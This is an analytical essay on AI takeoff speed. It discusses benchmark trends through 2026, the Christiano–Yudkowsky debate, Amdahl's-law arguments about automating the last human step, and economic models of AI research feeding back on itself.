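| Task | Range | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner to better than any human | 38 years |
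| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Untrained player to top professional | 21 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

Yudkowsky's claim that the village idiot and Einstein are close together in intelligence does not fit the history of board game programs well. Programs took decades to go from beginner to champion level, which would be surprising if the difference were tiny. However, the programmers had slow computers and little money for most of that time. Progress through the last part of the range could also be fast. Go programs played at the level of a strong amateur in 2012, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four years later, after DeepMind had put far more effort into the game than anyone before.

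Language models have crossed the human range faster. On Codeforces, OpenAI's models went from beating a ninth of the competitors to beating nearly all of them in about seven months of 2024. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, skilled people from other fields get about a third right, even with access to the web. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored slightly higher. By September 2024, a year and a half later, o1 outscored the people with doctorates whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison. However, the questions test knowledge and reasoning about known science, and doing research requires much more than that.

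When AI crosses the range of human performance quickly at each task, its generality rises suddenly only if it crosses that range at many tasks at the same time. The same is true of skills that each appear abruptly.

AI abilities have so far passed the human level both one at a time and together. AI reached the level of the best humans in image recognition, Go and programming contests at different points over roughly a decade. But reasoning models made large gains in science, programming and mathematics within about a year of one another, because developers found one training method that worked for all three. The method relies on checking answers, which is comparatively easy in these subjects. A measure that covers many subjects should show how much the timing of these gains mattered.

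### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Not every model is run on every benchmark, so Epoch estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' capability together, much as a chess rating takes account of a player's opponents. The unit is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

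| Model | Release | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

Most of these values come from Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, and the last comes from its page on GPT-6 Astra. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate of about 14 points a year. Among models without reasoning training, the rate was about 6 points a year.

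The change of method did bring a small step. When o1-mini appeared, it scored about four points above the trend line for the older kind of model, which put it eight months ahead at the old rate. That is far short of the ten years of progress at which AI Impacts starts to count a jump. The faster rate of progress that followed mattered more. Extending the old line to September 2026 gives a predicted score of about 145. Astra scored 22 points higher, a gain that would have taken more than three further years at the old rate. Forecasts can therefore be far too low even when no single model scores far above the one before.

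The newer trend line has been more accurate. Epoch fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and it predicts a score of 165.3 for the day of Astra's release in September, with a 90 percent interval from 162 to 170.8. Astra's score was about six weeks ahead of the line.

A straight line on this index is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the distance between scores depends on how psychologists constructed the scale. Nobody knows whether going from 140 to 150 adds as much real ability as going from 150 to 160. On another scale, the same results could curve sharply upward. Changing the scale would not change the order of the models, or the fact that each model that set a record came a few months after one that did nearly as well on the same tests.

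The index could also miss some changes. According to Epoch's description of the underlying method, the researchers had tested its ability to detect an acceleration only in a simple case with a single breakpoint, whereas a real acceleration might build up continuously. The index would also not reflect a sudden gain in an ability that no benchmark covers.

### Time horizons and their limit

METR's time horizons are measured in human working time, a more natural unit than the index's. The table lists the horizons at a 50 percent success rate.

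| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). Two months later, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth. In the January data, the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated that the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time doubles every four months or slightly longer.

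Growth in these figures sped up at around the same time as growth in Epoch's index, and by a similar factor. This is only mild confirmation that the acceleration was real, because Epoch's index includes METR's results. No model stands out from the newer trend. A horizon that doubled every 89 days would have grown from 5.3 hours to about 9.4 between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is not far above that, given how imprecise such estimates are.

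METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too short. A model that could work alone for three days and one that could do so for a year might both be listed as "at least 16 hours". If time horizons rise sharply as AI approaches human level, METR's tests could not have shown it in 2026. The tests support gradual progress up to about two working days, but they do not measure the longer range where a person's ability to manage long projects would matter most.

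### A steep rise beside a steady index

Among recent results, scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark come closest to a sudden jump. The scores below are from the private set of games that ARC Prize uses for official results.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | September | 99.9% |

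A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize compares models using a standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The other harness let Astra use features OpenAI designed to manage long records of earlier moves. The last two rows show the same model on the same day, so the difference between them comes from the harness, not from progress over time. With the standard harness, the best score rose from half a percent to almost two-thirds in under six months. Over the same period, the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points, slightly more than usual.

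Much of the contrast comes from how a test score depends on general capability. Epoch AI fits each benchmark with a *logistic* curve, which is flat near zero, steep in the middle and flat again near 100 percent. A simple version is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's index, *D* is the difficulty of the test, and *a* determines how steep the curve is. A model whose index equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The table shows three invented tests with *a* = 0.5.

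| Model's index | Test with difficulty 150 | Test with difficulty 165 | Test with difficulty 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 | 92% | 0.7% | Practically 0 |
| 160 | 99% | 8% | Practically 0 |
| 165 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.06% |
| 170 | Practically 100% | 92% | 0.7% |

At the recent rate of progress, each row is about four months after the one above it. The index rises evenly, but the score on the middle test goes from under 1 percent to over 90 percent in little more than a year, while scores on the others hardly change. Researchers keep writing new tests that the best models fail, so at almost any time scores on some test are rising quickly. That test also tends to get the most attention. A single test has little effect on a broad measure. If one of forty equally weighted scores rises by 60 percentage points, the average rises by 1.5 points.

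ARC Prize's scoring method made the curve even steeper. It divides the number of actions a person needs by the number an AI takes, then squares the result. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 gets 25 percent for that level, and an AI that takes 100 gets 1 percent. Some of the models that scored below 1 percent may have been making slow progress that barely raised their scores.

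I doubt that this explains everything, though.

GPT-5.5 had an index of 158.7 and scored 0.43 percent, while Claude Opus 5 had an index of 161.6 and scored 30 percent. A logistic curve through those two points predicts that Astra, whose index was five points higher than Claude Opus 5's, would score above 99 percent on the standard harness, but it scored 62.7 percent. The 90 percent ranges of the index values overlap, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the models differ in something that matters a great deal for unfamiliar games and much less for most other tests. Keeping track of what has already happened in a game is a plausible candidate, since better management of earlier moves raised the scores of both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

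Epoch had proposed looking for an unusual benchmark like this to choose between the deep and contingent explanations. In spring 2026, the top models on the index could do almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, which fits the contingent explanation. The rapid improvement afterwards is harder to interpret. Developers may have trained on similar games once the test was public, or models may have improved at many tasks, including these games. Epoch also warned that people notice a benchmark because the best models do badly on it, so a single striking failure is weaker evidence than it seems.

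### The Mathematical Olympiad forecast

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky forecast whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, a question that has since been settled. Contestants write proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Christiano put the probability below 8 percent, while Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

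In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Each scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold. The Olympiad's markers confirmed DeepMind's score, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Eliezer Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal by 2025 a higher probability than Paul Christiano had.

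Yudkowsky had not done much better than Christiano, since both men had thought a gold medal unlikely. If their probabilities were 16 and 8 percent, the outcome favours Yudkowsky's view by a factor of two. Someone who had seen a one-in-three chance that his general picture of AI was right and Christiano's wrong would raise it to one in two. Any other event to which one forecaster had given twice the other's probability would justify an update of the same size. Christiano wrote before the result that a gold medal might move him from a 30 to a 50 percent chance of a fast takeoff, which is a slightly larger update.

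Paul Christiano gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He usually counted the sixth problem as the hardest, but he would use the third if the sixth was algebra and the third was combinatorics. That exception applied in 2024. DeepMind's system solved the sixth problem that year, which only five contestants managed, but it failed the third, so the result did not count. In 2025 the sixth problem counted, and neither OpenAI's nor Google DeepMind's system solved it.

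The forecast was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is little evidence of whether progress was smooth. DeepMind's 2024 system scored 28 points, one short of gold, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language for it, and it took up to three days on some of them. A year later, the new systems read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the time limit. Christiano could cite the weaker 2024 system as evidence of gradual progress, while Yudkowsky could reply that it came only a year earlier and that most forecasters in 2021 would have been surprised by both results.

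## Whether gradual gains in ability can have a sudden effect

AI could transform the world suddenly even if its abilities never jump. It might take over the last step that still needed a person in some process, so that the whole process runs at a computer's speed. Or it might speed up AI research, so that each improvement brings the next one sooner.

### The last human step

Suppose a job takes people a year. AI then does a share *f* of the work a thousand times faster than people can, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The human part takes 1 − *f* years and AI's part takes *f*/1000, so the whole job goes faster by a factor of

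1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/1000)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work AI does | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 98% | 48 |
| 99% | 91 |
| 100% | 1,000 |

Raising the share of research tasks handed to AI from 90 to 91 percent adds only about 1 to the speed-up, but going from 98 to 99 percent adds 43, and the last percentage point adds 909. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that AI companies will find it increasingly hard to keep people in the process, because each task they hand over speeds up their research more than the last, and their competitors are handing over tasks too.

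The apparent jump at the end of the table depends on the last row's assumption that AI goes directly from being unable to do the final 1 percent to doing it a thousand times faster than people. If AI at first only matches people at that work, the total doesn't change.

| AI's speed at the last 1% (human = 1) | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 91 |
| 2 | 167 |
| 10 | 503 |
| 100 | 917 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |

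The total rises steeply but continuously as AI gets faster at the last task. It jumps only if AI is already fast at that task when it first becomes able to do it.

Christiano made a similar point in 2018 about processes that become fully automatic. He expected that by the time people dropped out of a process, they would have been improving its output only modestly, so removing them would not cause a sudden jump in output. Yudkowsky said this had little to do with his view. He also thought it poorly described how cars replaced horses, or how people stopped being able to help programs play Go. Chess fits Christiano's account better, because for some years after a computer beat the world champion, a person working with a program could still beat a program alone.

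AI is often fast at a task long before it is good at it, so people have to check its work. Suppose AI attempts the last 1 percent of a job almost instantly, and checking an attempt takes a person a tenth as long as doing the work. If one attempt in ten succeeds, checking takes as long as doing the work, and the overall speedup stays at about 91 times. At a success rate of 30 percent the speedup is about 230 times, and at 100 percent it is about 500 times. When people trust the system enough to stop checking, the speedup only doubles again.

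However, if checking takes as long as doing the work, the total stays at 91 until people stop checking, then jumps to 1,000 without any change in the AI's ability.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that sessions with its model Claude are idle about 80 percent of the time, waiting for a person to respond. Without the waiting, those sessions would finish about five times as fast, even if the model didn't improve.

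Other bottlenecks can remain even when a project no longer needs people. AI researchers, for example, have to wait for training runs. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and can't be shortened, the project can never go more than five times as fast, even with no people in it. Similarly, as factories became more productive, overall economic growth came to depend more on work such as teaching and nursing, where productivity rises slowly.

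### Chain reactions and crossover points

Christiano also argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that this is not how feedback works, returning to his comparison with a nuclear pile. He wrote that there is a "very huge gap" between how a pile behaves when each neutron leads to 0.999 further neutrons and how it behaves when each leads to 1.001. Two AI systems might differ just as slightly and have completely different effects.

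He is right about the eventual outcome, but a process just above the threshold needs many rounds to grow much. At a factor of 1.001, each doubling takes nearly 700 rounds. If each round of AI improvement requires a new model and takes three months, progress would take 173 years to double at that factor, but five months at a factor of 1.5. A sudden takeoff therefore requires the factor to rise well above one, or to stay above one while the rounds become very short.

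Yudkowsky's other argument comes from human history. People went from being mediocre at improving their mental tools to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time by the standards of evolution. By analogy, he thought AI might go from being mediocre at self-improvement to being great at it in a month, or even an hour.

Christiano thought this was wrong about the moment when AI overtakes people. AI's contribution to AI research starts small and grows, and it overtakes the human contribution when the two are about equal. If AI's usefulness has been doubling about once a year, it should still be doubling at about that rate then. He saw no reason why AI would have to be able to double its abilities in ten seconds before it overtook people. That would be like predicting that human culture had to become infinitely fast to overtake biological evolution, when it only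 had to become faster than evolution.

The table gives an invented example in which human researchers contribute 1 unit of progress a year and AI's contribution doubles every year.

| Year | AI's contribution | Total | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 1.125 | |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 67% |
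| 6 | 8 | 9 | 80% |

Nothing special happens in year 3, when AI catches up with humans. But the same table would describe six months in which AI's contribution doubled every month. Christiano's argument therefore depends on how quickly AI is improving when it catches up. He estimated that rate from how quickly AI was already improving.

He himself forecast fast progress. He thought that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the speed might double again in six months, and again three months after that. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first would happen within a year.

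Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could identify the crossover. He asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been just as fast as evolution, and said he didn't know what to put on the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress. He also asked whether AI research would count as twice as fast if everything had sped up except the journal editors. Christiano answered that he meant the output of the whole field, including any bottlenecks. If a human gatekeeper came to limit progress, the field might never reach the doubling, in which case his prediction would have been wrong.

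The two routes to a sudden effect can combine. A slow human step can keep the feedback weak for years while AI gets better at everything else. If somebody then removes that step, the feedback may suddenly become strong.

### The condition for runaway growth

Economists have a standard way to model research that feeds on itself, which Shah and colleagues apply to AI. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, which is higher when a system needs less computation to reach the same ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give one example. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about two and a half times a year. The model is

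growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *A*^(−*β*) × *I*^*λ*

where *I* is the research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When *A* doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI research, so *I* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, so that the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before and *A* goes to infinity at a finite date. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

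The table shows what this means when the first doubling takes a year and *λ* is 0.8.

| *β* | *r* | Second doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 13.8 months | 20 years |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 10.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 9.1 months | 3.9 years |

The four cases look much alike at first. After only two doublings, it would be hard to tell growth that was about to run away from growth that was about to fade, especially with noisy data.

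Shah and colleagues report estimates of *r* that Ege Erdil and colleagues made in 2024 from the history of software research. For computer chess, which has the best data, *r* was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be slightly above 1. The typical estimate for other kinds of software, including computer vision and reinforcement learning, was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway growth is plausible enough to plan for. They consider it compatible with approximate continuity, because automated research would be a rapidly growing input.

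Real research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. The model leaves this out, so it overestimates what extra thinking can achieve. It also leaves out growth in the stock of chips, and this omission has the opposite effect.

Experts disagree about how likely explosive growth is. Shah and colleagues cite a survey in which the typical AI researcher gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Among economists, William Nordhaus concluded that such an acceleration was probably a century or more away, while Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

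### Davidson's forecast of three years

Davidson forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. The forecast comes from a model that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published in 2023. Astral Codex Ten explains that the model counts a task if AI could do it in principle, whether or not any company uses AI for it.

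Davidson measured the distance in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. He then divided the distance by how fast he expected effective compute to grow.

| Case | Extra effective compute needed | Growth per year | Time from 20 to 100 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10 times | 100 times | 6 months |
| Median | About 3,000 times | About 20 times | 3 years |
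| Conservative | 100 million times | About 3 times | 16 years |

Effective compute had grown about tenfold a year over the previous decade. Davidson expected spending to grow more slowly during the transition, because it could not keep multiplying forever. But he thought AI's help with research would more than offset this slowdown by roughly doubling the rate at which algorithms improved (on a logarithmic scale).

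*What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives about a 15 percent chance that a continuous takeoff would last less than a year, and about a 60 percent chance that it would last less than five, even though the model it summarizes has no built-in jump in ability. One reason takeoff could be this fast is that full automation might not be much harder than partial automation. Humans have only about three times as many synapses, the connections between brain cells, as chimpanzees, so an AI model perhaps three times as large might be enough. The other reason is that AI would already be improving very quickly by the time it could do a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

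The range in the table is enormous mostly because nobody had measured the distance. But Davidson also expected AI to automate much of AI research before it automated the same share of the wider economy, and that has held up well. By 2026, AI companies were using AI far more heavily than most other firms.

### How much AI research AI does

Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners who expect AGI to be far off should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of that research.

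The figures from AI companies are rising fast. Pistillo and colleagues collect several of them:

| Measure | Company | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| Share in which AI at least does large pieces under close direction | Anthropic | Above 90% |
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | Above 90% in November 2026 |
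| AI agents' workdays for each human workday in research | OpenAI | 5.7 in November 2026 |

These are the companies' own measurements, and none measures speed. Even if "leading" 26 percent of the work meant finishing it instantly, Amdahl's law would give a total speed-up of only 1.35 times if people did the rest at their usual pace. Anthropic also says that Claude does not work fully autonomously in any part of its research that the company measured. People still choose the overall direction and decide whether to start a large training run or release a model.

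Estimates of the actual speed-up vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic staff estimated a factor of about four for Claude Mythos Preview. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, and in METR's 2025 trial AI tools slowed programmers down. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better software.

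The most important question for takeoff is whether AI itself is improving faster. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in the pace of improvement. Two months later, according to Pistillo and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the company's internal AI systems had probably contributed. Both findings can be right if the doubling was very recent or applied only to tasks with clear goals.

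METR's result is close to the starting point of Christiano's countdown, when AI makes AI research twice as fast. But he meant the output of the entire field, while METR described one company and one kind of task. Some of the extra speed surely came from more chips and staff. Meanwhile, Epoch's broad index of capabilities had risen at a nearly constant rate for two years.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

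Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their condition is

return to research × response of research to AI × response of AI to algorithms > 1

Each term is an *elasticity*, which is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1 percent.

Suppose AI gains one extra point on Epoch's index, and this makes AI research 15 percent more productive. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the economists assume that 15 percent more research eventually makes algorithms about 15 percent more efficient. Each 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a 15 percent gain adds about one point. This matches the original gain, so the loop can continue without outside help.

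To see whether AI was that useful, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model gave engineers no clear benefit and that the later one quadrupled their productivity, as Anthropic's staff had claimed. That works out to a gain of 9 percent a point, less than the 15 percent needed. To reach 15 percent, AI would have had to make research more than nine times as productive over the same period.

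A loop of this strength still eventually more than doubles any improvement that comes from outside it. At 9 percent, one extra point leads to about 0.6 of a point more, which leads to about 0.36 more, and so on. Progress would speed up while the numbers of researchers and chips were growing and slow down when they stopped growing.

The 9 percent figure is an average, however, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If AI brought no benefit over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the recent figure would be 19 percent a point, well above the threshold. But the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it applies to people's work, which is only part of what research requires.

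The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold for the whole training process. With that figure and the same growth in research inputs, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the feedback would already sustain itself. If inputs have instead been growing fivefold a year while algorithms improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 23 percent. Input growth may well have sped up, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. So the calculation is useful mainly for identifying what AI companies would have to measure, and we can't use it to say with much confidence whether they have passed the threshold.

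Forecasters have mostly thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely in the near term. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Experts typically said 20 percent, and people with strong forecasting records said 8 percent.

### Growth spurts

Feedback that is strong enough to sustain itself today might later become too weak to do so. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of AI development much more than others, which could cause a *growth spurt* that ends when the other parts become the bottleneck. If training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient, the total computation falls by only about half. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most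 twice as fast on that chip.

Better algorithms may also need more chips. Many past improvements helped mainly in very large training runs, so automated researchers might discover methods that existing data centres are too small to exploit. AI companies can use their growing revenue to buy more chips. This creates another feedback loop, but a slower one that outsiders can interrupt more easily. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

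A growth spurt could nevertheless feel sudden to the people it affected. AI is best at work that a computer can check. If its progress sped up only in that kind of work, mathematicians and programmers might see years of gains in a few months, while people in most other professions noticed little. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

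They also describe how a system searching only for better benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn efficiently from their own work after release. Patel considers this kind of continual learning the main thing AI lacks. If he is right, gradual progress in a narrow field could end in a sudden gain in generality.
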